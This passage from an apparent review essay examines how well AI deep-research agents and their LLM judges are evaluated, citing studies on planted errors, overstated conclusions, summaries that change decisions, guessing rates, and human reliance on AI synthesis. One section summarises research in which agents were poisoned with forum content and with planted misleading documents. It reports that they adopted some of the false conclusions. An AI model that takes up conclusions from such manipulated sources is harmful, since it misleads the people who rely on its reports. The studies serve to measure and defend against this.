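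Newer results therefore need the judge's name beside them. Steel.dev lists 86.4% on DRACO for Claude Mythos 5, from a test Anthropic ran with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 80.4% with that judge and 58.8% in a test OpenRouter ran with a Gemini judge. Some of the rise from 70.5% to 86.4% may be real progress, but it is impossible to tell how much.

Wang and colleagues tested 11 judge setups against labels agreed by experts. Two or three experts checked each of 20 reports against its rubric, 402 criteria in all. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the experts' labels 84.3% of the time, and the worst 75.6%. The experts initially disagreed on 65 of the 402 labels (16%) and settled these by discussion.

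The least accurate judge was also the most consistent, giving the same verdict across three runs for 99% of the criteria. Close agreement between repeated gradings, which DRACO reports, therefore shows that a judge is consistent, not that it is accurate.

Judging errors also distort the percentages. Suppose a judge gets 16% of its verdicts wrong, equally often in each direction. A report that meets 90% of the criteria will score about 77%, while one that meets 50% will still score 50%. Good reports seem worse than they are, but the order doesn't change. This may be why the LifeSearch rankings matched people's rankings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.89, despite so many errors on individual criteria.

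Some of the disagreement between LLM judges and human experts arises because the experts disagree with each other. On DeepResearch Bench, the LLM judge agreed with experts about which of two reports was better 71.3% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 68.4% of the time. The judge predicts an expert's preference about as well as another expert does, but neither predicts it very well.

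*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports closer agreement with people from a more elaborate judge. The judge first scores each report against its own criteria, then compares pairs of reports, links their arguments to specific passages, and looks up claims that could affect the result. It matched people's overall preference on 69 of 80 pairs, or 86.25%. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 92%.

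The judge did much worse at noticing deliberate changes. Wu and colleagues gave it 119 revised reports for which people had confirmed the effect on quality, and it had to decide whether each revision was better, worse or about the same. Its macro F1 was 64.2%, but only 37.8% when it scored the two versions separately, as most rubric tests do. Guessing would give about 33% if the three outcomes were equally common.

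A judge comparing reports by two different systems can miss several differences and still pick the winner, because the reports differ in many ways. But two versions of one report may differ only in a single weak inference, which a list of fixed criteria may not cover. Close agreement with people's preferences also has the main weakness of blind comparisons, which is that readers miss hidden errors.

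### Specialists who missed planted errors

If judges are measured against experts, it matters how often the experts are right. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DeepFact* by hiding claims with known answers among the ones experts had to check.

PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health, education and control theory each proposed six research questions in an area where they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author. Deep research agents wrote a report on each question, and each specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The researchers then picked about 40 claims per report, favouring important and risky ones, and the specialist judged whether the research literature supported each claim, contradicted it or left it open.

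About a quarter of the items were hidden tests. For most of these, the team took a real sentence from a report and inserted the kind of error agents make, such as crediting a finding to the wrong paper, reversing cause and effect, or dropping a qualification. The rest were narrow claims the team had checked against the cited source. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

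The specialists correctly judged 87 of the 143 hidden items in the final test set, or 60.8%. Because 120 of the items were false, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. Such a checker would be useless, but the comparison shows that the specialists' main mistake was accepting false claims. At most 23 of their correct answers were on true claims, so they caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 planted errors, or 53% to 73%, in their own fields and in reports they had chosen themselves.

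The team's remedy is a procedure called audit-then-score, which treats the answer key as something that people can correct:

1. Experts label the claims and give their reasons.
2. An AI agent, the challenger, checks the same claims.
3. Where the agent disagrees with the key, it submits its own label with evidence.
4. An auditor, here the original expert, compares the two arguments and changes the label if the agent's evidence is stronger.
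5. The team scores the agent against the corrected key.

The specialists worked alone in the first round and then audited three increasingly capable agents. DeepFact-Eval is the team's own fact-checking agent.

| Round | Challenger | Correct on hidden items | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
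| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The specialists didn't simply accept whatever the agent proposed. The team also tracked what happened to each hidden item, and the totals match the first audit round. Converted into numbers of items, they are:

| Expert at first | Agent | Expert after the audit | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
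| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The agent alone was right on about 73% of the items and the specialists alone on 61%, but together they were right on 80%. The specialists changed their minds in 32 of the 40 cases where only the agent was right, and the agent misled them in 4 of the 23 where only they were right. Choosing between two arguments is evidently easier than finding the evidence from scratch.

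The last row shows the method's main weakness. If the expert and the agent make the same mistake, there is no dispute to audit, so the mistake remains unless a stronger agent, or one that makes different mistakes, disputes the claim. Part of the improvement may also come from specialists rechecking difficult claims. The main experiment can't rule this out because it had no group that rechecked its labels without an agent.

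The scoring could also be circular, because the agents help write the key that the team later uses to score them. The hidden items protect against this because their answers don't depend on any agent. Huang and colleagues also plan a fresh expert audit whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the labels.

The study casts doubt on older tests that rely on one pass by experts. The DeepFact-Eval agent matched 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, an existing set of scientific claims, and its estimated accuracy rose to 94.7% after the team examined the disagreements. The corrected figure is probably too high, because the team didn't check for cases where the agent and the label agreed but were both wrong.

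### Beating people without an answer key

If experts are often wrong, a more accurate system will seem to make mistakes whenever it disagrees with them. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows how to prove, in some cases, that a model is more accurate than people even when nobody knows the right answers. The method applies to tasks with a fixed set of labels, such as deciding whether a source supports a claim.

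The first part of the proof uses disagreement to limit how accurate people can be. If two people give different labels, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose $K$ people label the same items, and $a_{ij}$ is the share of items on which persons $i$ and $j$ agree, with $a_{ii} = 1$ because everyone agrees with themselves. The average person's accuracy can't be higher than

$$U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} a_{ij}}$$

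Two people who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that when one person is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. Two people with accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$ are then both right at least $p_i p_j$ of the time, so $a_{ij} \ge p_i p_j$. Averaging over all pairs and taking the square root gives the bound.

For example, the two doctors who checked SciConBench's precision labels agreed on 69% of the facts. The formula gives $\sqrt{(2 + 2 \times 0.69)/4} = 0.92$, so their average accuracy was at most 92%. Leaving out each doctor's agreement with themselves gives a tighter but approximate limit of $\sqrt{0.69}$, or 83%. High agreement proves much less about accuracy, because two people can share the same misconception.

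The second part sets a minimum for the model's true accuracy. This minimum is $L$, the share of items on which the model matches the people's combined label, such as a majority vote. It holds if, when the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than the same wrong one. If $L$ is greater than $U$, the model is more accurate than the average person.

Suppose five people label a set of claims and each pair agrees on 70% of them. Then

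$$U = \sqrt{\frac{5 + 20 \times 0.70}{25}} = \sqrt{0.76} \approx 0.872$$

If a model matches the majority vote on 92% of the claims, it is right at least 92% of the time and the average person at most 87.2%. These percentages come from a sample, so the proof also needs a margin for chance. With $N$ items, the confidence is at least

$$1 - e^{-2Nt_u^2} - e^{-2Nt_l^2}$$

where $t_u$ and $t_l$ are allowances for error in the two measurements, small enough that the model still comes out ahead. In this example, 1,000 claims give a confidence of only about 71%, but 3,000 give more than 99%.

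Xu and colleagues applied the method to existing models that classified the sentiment of a text or judged whether one sentence follows from another. They concluded that several were very probably better than the average human labeller. This is a modest meaning of "superhuman", because a panel can be more accurate than its average member. If the five people in the example made independent mistakes on yes-or-no questions, each would be right about 82% of the time, but their majority vote about 95% of the time. Under this method, the model would count as better than the average member even though it might still be worse than the panel.

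The assumptions could also fail in research. Cochrane's reviewers and their critics Hemilä and Chalker disagree about whether the zinc evidence is strong, so if one side is right, the other is wrong. For two people who always give opposite answers to yes-or-no questions, the tighter version of the first bound would be zero, even though one of them is right every time and their average accuracy is 50%. (The full version survives this case, with a limit of 71%.)

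The assumption about the model is more worrying, because language models learn from text that people wrote. If a false claim appears in most textbooks, the experts may accept it and the model may repeat it. If the panel was wrong about 10% of the claims and the model made exactly the same mistakes, the method would put the model's accuracy at 100% when it was really 90%.

The method seems poorly suited to screening for systematic reviews, even though Cochrane already requires two people to judge each study. Most records are obviously irrelevant, so the two usually agree. If they agree on 98% of records, $U$ is 99.5%, and a model would have to match their combined decision on more than 99.5% of records to pass. The method also measures accuracy, which is a poor guide to screening when so few records are relevant.

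## Where the errors in fast, broad synthesis come from

An AI system can be more accurate than a person on each claim and still produce a report with more mistakes in it, simply because the report is longer. Here is an invented example:

| | Claims | Accuracy | Correct | Wrong | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI report | 300 | 95% | 285 | 15 | 0.00002% |
| Human report | 60 | 90% | 54 | 6 | 0.18% |

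Praise for the AI report's coverage and complaints about its 15 errors can both be justified. Its 240 extra claims add 231 correct statements and nine wrong ones, which is worthwhile for a reader looking for leads but not for one who will act on every claim.

The last column uses the same formula as for perfect WideSearch tables, which gives $0.95^{300}$, or about 2 in 10 million, for the AI report. Clustered errors make a perfect report more likely, even if the average number of errors is still 15. If the 300 claims come from 60 sources, five from each, and misreading a source makes all five claims wrong, the chance of a perfect report is $0.95^{60}$, or nearly 5%.

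Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured this in practice in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*. They had four AI agents write 1,440 memos about 30 companies, using only official documents such as quarterly filings. A program then checked 77,272 claims from the memos against those documents. The fourth column below shows the result of applying the independence formula to the second and third.

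| | Claims per memo | Claims the documents contradict | Memos with an error, if independent | Memos with an error, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 37% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41% |

Fewer than 2% of claims were wrong, but about four memos in ten contained at least one wrong claim. Codex had the fewest faulty memos but averaged three errors in each, about twice as many as the other agents. A third of its errors were false statements that a company had not disclosed some figure. In a memo on Home Depot, it stated in three sections that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, although the earnings release gave the figure as 0.8%.

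Human reviewers checked 200 of the contradictions and confirmed 94% of them. The true error rate may be higher than the table shows, because the program left another 5% to 11% of claims unresolved. Luo and colleagues didn't test memos by human analysts.

### Accuracy by type of claim

Kosmos, an AI system from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal and alternates between analysing the data and searching the literature for up to 12 hours. It reads 1,500 papers in an average run. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), including Skarlinski and others who built PaperQA2, asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of the system's reports. The scientists had to reproduce each result or find support for it in the literature, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited.

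They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. The rate was 85.5% (47 of 55) for statements from data analysis and 82.1% (23 of 28) for statements from the literature, but only 57.9% (11 of 19) for interpretations that combined the two. With so few interpretations, their true accuracy rate could plausibly be from 36% to 77%. The gap between interpretations and all the other statements is probably real, but the gap between interpretations and literature statements alone could be due to chance.

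One Kosmos run shows how an interpretation can go wrong even when the measurements are right. While studying why cooling protects the brains of mice, Kosmos correctly found signs that cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It also concluded that the cells were not making more of them from scratch, but the data couldn't support this because they showed only how much of each substance was present at one moment, not how fast the cells were producing it.

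Interpretation is harder for people too, and nobody gave human-written reports the same test. Still, the overall figure of 79.4% overstates how reliable Kosmos's conclusions are, because fewer than a fifth of the statements were interpretations.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), the AI Agent Team at OPPO, a Chinese phone maker, classified the failures in about 1,000 reports. Its test, FINDER, consists of 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench with more detailed instructions and 419 checklist items. Five language models read the agents' output and proposed labels for the failures. Over several rounds, the team merged these labels and checked samples with human experts, ending with a list of 14 kinds of failure called DEFT.

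| Class | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 28.1% | Shallow analysis (11.1%), misunderstood requirements (10.6%) |
| Retrieval | 33.1% | Too little outside information (16.3%), failure to verify (8.7%) |
| Generation | 38.8% | Invented content (19.0%), content that departs from the request (10.7%) |

Invented content was the most common kind of failure, at 18.95% of the total. Because this is a share of failures, it doesn't show how much of the average report was made up. The sample also included several weak open systems from 2025.

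Invented content tended to occur alongside too little searching. An agent that hasn't found a suitable method or reference may make up a plausible one instead. The team calls this "strategic content fabrication", but counting failures can't show that they were strategic.

The team concludes that agents have more trouble integrating evidence than understanding the task. Its figures don't clearly support this, since misunderstood requirements make up 10.6% of failures and failures to integrate information only 2.9%. This may be partly because the categories overlap. When models in DeepFinance noted that the buyer could choose the closing date but didn't use this to lower the offer, a grader could have called it either poor integration or shallow analysis.

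### Weak sources and unopened pages

Unlike a Cochrane team, a deep research agent takes much of what it reads from the open web. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examined 176 questions on subjects including medicine, personal finance and shopping. User-written sites such as forums supplied 17% to 23% of the pages three open agents retrieved, and 12.1% of the citations in commercial systems such as Gemini Deep Research. Forums are a poor source on drug doses, though they may be the best place to learn which vacuum cleaners break.

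Agents also trust documents that they could recognise as unreliable. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote documents that argued for false conclusions and gave them to agents doing research. Language models consistently classified these documents as misleading when asked to check them, but agents still adopted some of the conclusions in their reports. How often this happened depended on a document's style and apparent authority. Its position in the search results made little difference, and neither did adding more misleading documents after the first. Extra checks before and after the research reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

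Reading order can also matter. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) reports that, in a test called DeepHalluBench, agents favoured evidence they had met early or repeatedly. Repetition is a bad guide to reliability on the web, where ten news stories may all rely on one press release.

Reading more sources can cause errors as well as create more places for them to occur. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but the facts in their reports matched those pages much less reliably. The match got worse as the agents searched more. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* identifies the dominant failure in deep research as long-context overload, in which a model has more text than it can use well.

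Agents often cite pages they haven't read. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, checked the logs of two current models with web search. GPT-5.6 Luna had opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 had opened 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, roughly a hundred words. A snippet that short may well contain a study's main result but has little room for its limitations.

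### How qualifiers get lost

Suppose a trial finds that zinc lozenges shortened colds among its adult participants, and a summary states that zinc shortens colds. The summary omits the form of zinc, the age group and the fact that this was one trial. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for changes like this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as broader if it moved from specific people to a general category, from the past tense to the present, or from describing a result to recommending an action.

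In one example, a trial found that dulaglutide, given once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Claude models had the lowest rates, between zero and 20%. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries with those experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries. Because this is a ratio of odds, broad conclusions were less than 4.85 times as common. If 30% of the human summaries had contained one, for example, the AI figure would be about 68%.

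The measure is strict enough to count changing "coffee did not increase" to "coffee does not increase" as an overgeneralisation, though many readers wouldn't mind the change. Peters and Chin-Yee also judged only whether the original text had made the broader claims, not whether those claims were justified.

They suspect that training is partly responsible, because the people who rate answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), suggests that another cause may be that models overrate the credibility of sweeping statements.

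Singha Roy and colleagues tested newer systems on whole research reports. They use the word "smoothing" for a conclusion that some of the evidence supports but that is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. One AI agent searches the cited documents for support and another for objections and limits. A judge model then rates each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). These are the results on one of their four sets of questions:

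| | Materially overstated (3 to 5) | Severely overstated (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

The exact rates are uncertain, because when the judge rated a claim 3 or higher, one of the two human annotators agreed only 62% of the time. The differences between systems are large enough that the ranking of the OpenAI, Claude and Gemini systems is probably right. Claude models overgeneralised least when summarising single papers in 2025 but overstated more than OpenAI's here, so a good result on summaries may not carry over to synthesis.

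The researchers then gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents they had cited and told them to match their claims to the evidence. The share of materially overstated claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone helped much less. Telling a model to mention a study's limits helps little if it has seen only a snippet, and a model with the full text may still leave the limits out without being told to include them.

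In the 2025 study, telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The newer instructions specifically addressed the strength of claims, and the newer models may also follow instructions better.

### Summaries that change a decision

A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still lead its reader to a different decision than the original would. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, using documents from the large American companies in the S&P 100: 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts. GPT-5.4 mini condensed each document to 4% or 5% of its length. Two other small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then read either the original or the summary and judged the company's prospects as bearish,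 neutral or bullish, roughly equivalent to sell, hold or buy.

| | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed after reading the summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Decision changed after rereading the original | 7.0% | 5.7% |

The second row shows how often the models changed their decisions by chance, averaged across the two models. Gemini alone was less stable, with rates of about 11% and 9% according to the newsletter klementoninvesting, but the summaries changed decisions far more often than that.

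The main cause seems to be missing context. Lee and colleagues split the filings into single facts and found that 25% were context, such as a comparison or a caveat that affects how to read a headline number, compared with 9% in the summaries. When a summary had changed a decision, adding the missing context back restored the original decision in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of random or routine facts restored it in only 16% to 19%.

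Asking the summariser to keep such context reduced the rate of changed decisions for filings from 31.5% to 21.2%. A more elaborate method, in which an agent compares two models' summaries and checks their disagreements against the source, reduced it to 19.5%.

Deep research agents face the same risk when subagents condense their findings for a lead agent. If a subagent reports that zinc shortens colds by 2.37 days but leaves out that the evidence is low-certainty, the lead agent can't recover that caveat without returning to the source.

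A changed decision isn't necessarily worse, because the decision based on the full filing may have been wrong. In a commercial forecasting product, predictions from ordinary summaries matched later share returns less well than predictions from the full documents, while predictions from the checked summaries matched them 8.3% better. Condensing a document can therefore remove noise as well as evidence. The study also used small, cheap models as readers, and human analysts might notice a missing caveat.

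### Guessing instead of declining

When a model doesn't know something, it can say so or guess. A test called AA-Omniscience measures this with 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it didn't answer correctly:

$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{questions declined}}$$

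Rates vary widely among leading models. In autumn 2026 Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, listed 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Its October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, and its November post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These figures measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, not how often it is wrong overall. A model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest will be wrong on only about 6% of questions.

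Rates were much higher a year earlier, at 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, 81% for GPT-5.1 and 64% for Grok 4, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly, so out of 100 questions it got about 41 wrong and declined 6. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54, as Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so together with the 11% guessing rate it implies about 59 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 37 refusals. The newer model knows only slightly more, and most of the improvement comes from declining questions it would have got wrong. (The test changed slightly between the two results, so the comparison is approximate.)

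Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes models' habit of guessing to earlier tests, which rewarded correct answers without penalising wrong ones. Training a model to do well on such tests encourages it to attempt every question, as FutureHouse's biologists did when wrong answers were not penalised.

AA-Omniscience tests knowledge of facts, so it is only indirect evidence about agents that can search. It is most relevant when a search fails and the agent must either leave a gap in its report or guess a figure. Guessing less makes a report more precise but makes it seem to cover less, so a grader who rewards breadth may prefer the worse report.

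### Fewer inventions, but still too much certainty

Invented content is the type of error that has declined most, especially when a model is given the source. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 matched or beat senior trainees on an exam for orthopaedic surgeons, but a third of the references it gave were invented or misrepresented. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), the same model was given research papers to answer questions about, and it invented or distorted nothing in 75 answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro also made no such errors, and smaller models made a few, though omissions were more common.

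Guessing has fallen sharply in Google's models and less in OpenAI's. There is too little evidence to say whether newer agents choose better sources.

Overstatement has been more persistent. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* found that GPT-5 could distinguish types of study and recognise weak evidence, but often exaggerated how strong the evidence was. Asked whether an operation to fix the shoulder blade in place helps people with muscular dystrophy, GPT-5 noted that there were no randomised trials but answered "yes" instead of "no evidence". Agents in the SciConBench logs made the same mistake. In the smoothing test, almost none of the conclusions from Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, were fundamentally misleading, but about half were materially overstated.

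The errors that remain are also harder to notice. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citing a source that doesn't exist from citing a real source that doesn't support the claim. A program can often catch a nonexistent page by trying the link. An overstated claim usually cites a real source that partly supports it, so someone has to read that source, and perhaps several others, to find what the report left out.

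## What happens when people rely on AI synthesis

An overstated claim does little harm if somebody reads the cited source before acting on it. How much users gain from an agent's speed depends on whether they check its work and how long checking takes. Benchmarks rarely measure either, so the best evidence comes from people who use AI in their jobs and from audits of answers the public already receives.

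### Analysts with more sources and less accurate forecasts

In December 2023 FactSet, a company that sells financial data, added an AI tool called Mercury to its platform at no extra charge. Analysts could ask it questions in plain language, and it searched FactSet's databases and drew charts. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, used the launch as a natural experiment, in which an outside event changed who had the tool.

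The study used reports that 413 teams of analysts at 21 brokerages wrote between January 2022 and October 2024. It compared how reports citing FactSet changed after the launch with how other reports changed over the same period, allowing for differences between analysts, companies and dates. GPT-4o-mini counted the sources, topics and methods in each report.

| | Change in FactSet reports, relative to others |
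|---|---|
| Distinct sources | +26% |
| Topics covered | +24% |
| Analytical methods | +21% |
| Accuracy of earnings forecasts | −0.157 standard deviations |
| Unusual trading around publication | −21% |

The average FactSet report went from about 19 sources to 24. More of the reports also came out within three days of a company's results.

But the forecasts became less accurate relative to those of other analysts. The average forecast in the sample beat the median of recent forecasts for the same company by 0.435 standard deviations, so the loss would cancel more than a third of that lead. The loss was concentrated among analysts who followed many companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day, while analysts with lighter workloads lost little or no accuracy.

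Xue and colleagues conclude that the tool gave busy analysts more evidence than they had time to verify and reconcile. After the launch, FactSet reports contained a more conflicting mix of good and bad signs about earnings, and reports with conflicting signs tended to have worse forecasts.

Another possibility is that some of what the AI supplied was false. Nobody checked its claims against their sources, but Xue and colleagues tested the idea indirectly. They trained a machine-learning model to predict earnings from the signs in each report, the company's accounts and other analysts' recent forecasts. The model's accuracy did not fall for the newer FactSet reports, which suggests that the information in them was no worse. The test may have missed errors, though, because the model could have relied on the accounts and the other forecasts even if some of the new signs were wrong.

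The study also had data only on who cited FactSet, not on who used Mercury, and some analysts in the comparison group probably used ChatGPT. Xue and colleagues expect both problems to make the measured effects smaller than the real ones. They found no similar change in reports citing Bloomberg or two other data companies, so an industry-wide trend is an unlikely explanation. The tool is now three years old, and a current one might do more of the reconciling.

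Klement (2026), in *The upside of AI for investment analysis*, reports only the encouraging half of these results. Klement tells investors that AI significantly improved analysts' reports, as long as they set aside hallucinations, which the study didn't check, but doesn't mention that forecasts became less accurate on average. One reader replied that counts of sources and topics rise whenever text becomes easier to produce, and asked whether forecasts had become more accurate.

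### The same model with different papers

*Writing literature reviews with AI* (Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of using AI to write one literature review. The researchers, at the London School of Economics, chose a subject they knew well, how food systems change, and started from 280 papers. For Review A, a language model selected the papers and wrote the text. For Review B, the researchers selected the papers and the same model wrote the text from the same prompt. They edited Review B into Review C, more than doubling its length, and then used the model to help produce three more versions.

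Review A was mainstream, technocratic and politically neutral. Review B was critical and paid close attention to power, because the researchers had picked more work from outside the dominant Western research community. Nobody had asked for either slant. The two selections of papers overlapped by only 20%.

That figure shows how much a review can depend on the choice of papers, a step its readers don't see. The model didn't necessarily choose badly, since two groups of people might also have chosen different papers.

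Lahlou and colleagues found that AI could widen a review's coverage and improve its quality, but saved less time than they had expected. Every version seemed well written and well informed at first glance. Only someone who knew the field could find the gaps, biases and vague statements, and only by reading more closely. People normally get to know a field by reading its literature, which is the work the AI was supposed to save them. Better prompts could fix most of the faults, but not the missing papers, because users can't ask for a paper they don't know exists.

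In this study, one team judged its own reviews on a single topic, and the researchers knew how each version had been made. They didn't run a trial that timed people working with and without AI, so we can't tell from this study how many hours the AI saved.

### AI Overviews and their links

Most people meet AI synthesis in Google's AI Overviews, where few will do the close reading that Lahlou's team did. At the request of The New York Times, the start-up Oumi tested the Overviews on 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers. It ran the test in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026 after the change to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, according to The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?*

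Oumi also checked whether the linked pages fully supported the correct answers. The share that lacked full support rose from 37% to 56%, as The Decoder reports. Multiplying the two results gives the share of answers that were correct and that a user could also confirm from the links:

| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 91% |
| Correct, but links don't fully support the answer | 31% | 51% |
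| Correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |

The newer system was wrong less often, but its answers were harder to check. A user who follows a link and finds no support for the answer can't tell whether the answer or the link is wrong.

Google objects that SimpleQA contains incorrect answers, and a spokesperson said the study had "serious holes". Oumi also did the checking with its own AI, which can make mistakes. These problems cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on the change between the two rounds, which used the same questions.

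Oumi's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour depends on the further assumptions that every Google search produces an Overview and that ordinary searches are as hard as the test questions. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. SimpleQA's questions are also simpler than the medical questions on which OpenEvidence and Google's tools left out much of what Cochrane's reviewers had found.

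A larger audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), examined 98,020 separate claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. This figure is not directly comparable with the other audit's 56%, because the two audits counted different things. If an answer contains seven claims and each has an 11% chance of lacking support, at least one will lack support in 56% of answers. The exact match is a coincidence, since the audits used different questions, but the calculation shows that both results can be true.

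People also overstate findings. The investment newsletter klementoninvesting told readers that the Overview gave no source or an irrelevant one in 56% of cases. Oumi had found only that the links did not completely support the answer.

### Supervising agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers use AI more heavily than almost anyone, and they are well placed to notice its mistakes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finished tasks on their own:

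| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. These percentages don't carry over to research reports, because none of the tasks were literature synthesis. The experience of supervising an agent that produces work faster than a person can read it does carry over.

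OpenAI measured its own agents and warned that part of the improvement in their success rate may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). If researchers have learned to hand over the tasks that agents do well, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same.

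Udinmwen (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* that the agents still needed close supervision, because work that seemed finished could contain mistakes. In OpenAI's earlier figures, which Fortune (2026) covered in September, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. Some researchers complained of "AI slop" that they had to review closely before running anything at a larger scale. Even so, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, so they evidently find the supervision worthwhile.

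A rough calculation shows how a higher success rate changes what a researcher can afford to spend on checking. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, a failed attempt is useless, and the check always reveals whether the agent succeeded. If $p$ is the success rate, handing the task over saves time on average only when

$$\text{checking time} < p \times 3 \text{ hours}$$

The check has to take less than 41 minutes at the March success rate of 23%, but can take up to 83 minutes at the October rate of 46%. So an agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save time if its failures are quick to recognise.

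But the amount of work to check has also grown. By October, each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent activity per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. A researcher who spent all of an eight-hour day supervising would have 84 minutes for each working day of agent activity.

### Research by 936 agents

From August to November 2026, 35 laboratories let AI agents carry out research and publish it on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing scientific preprints. People set the broad themes and budgets. Times Higher Education reports that the 936 agents chose the hypotheses, ran the experiments and published 936 studies. Most agents took one study from literature review to publication, on subjects such as how to train language models and how those models work internally.

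The project's researchers had two AI judges score 202 of the agents' papers and comparable recent preprints by people, without telling the judges which were which, according to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report.

| | Agents' papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour, out of 10 | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Fit between claims and evidence, out of 10 | 9.32 | 7.23 |
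| Novelty, out of 10 | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance, out of 10 | 7.04 | 7.34 |
| Introduced a new method, concept or problem | 20% | 89% |

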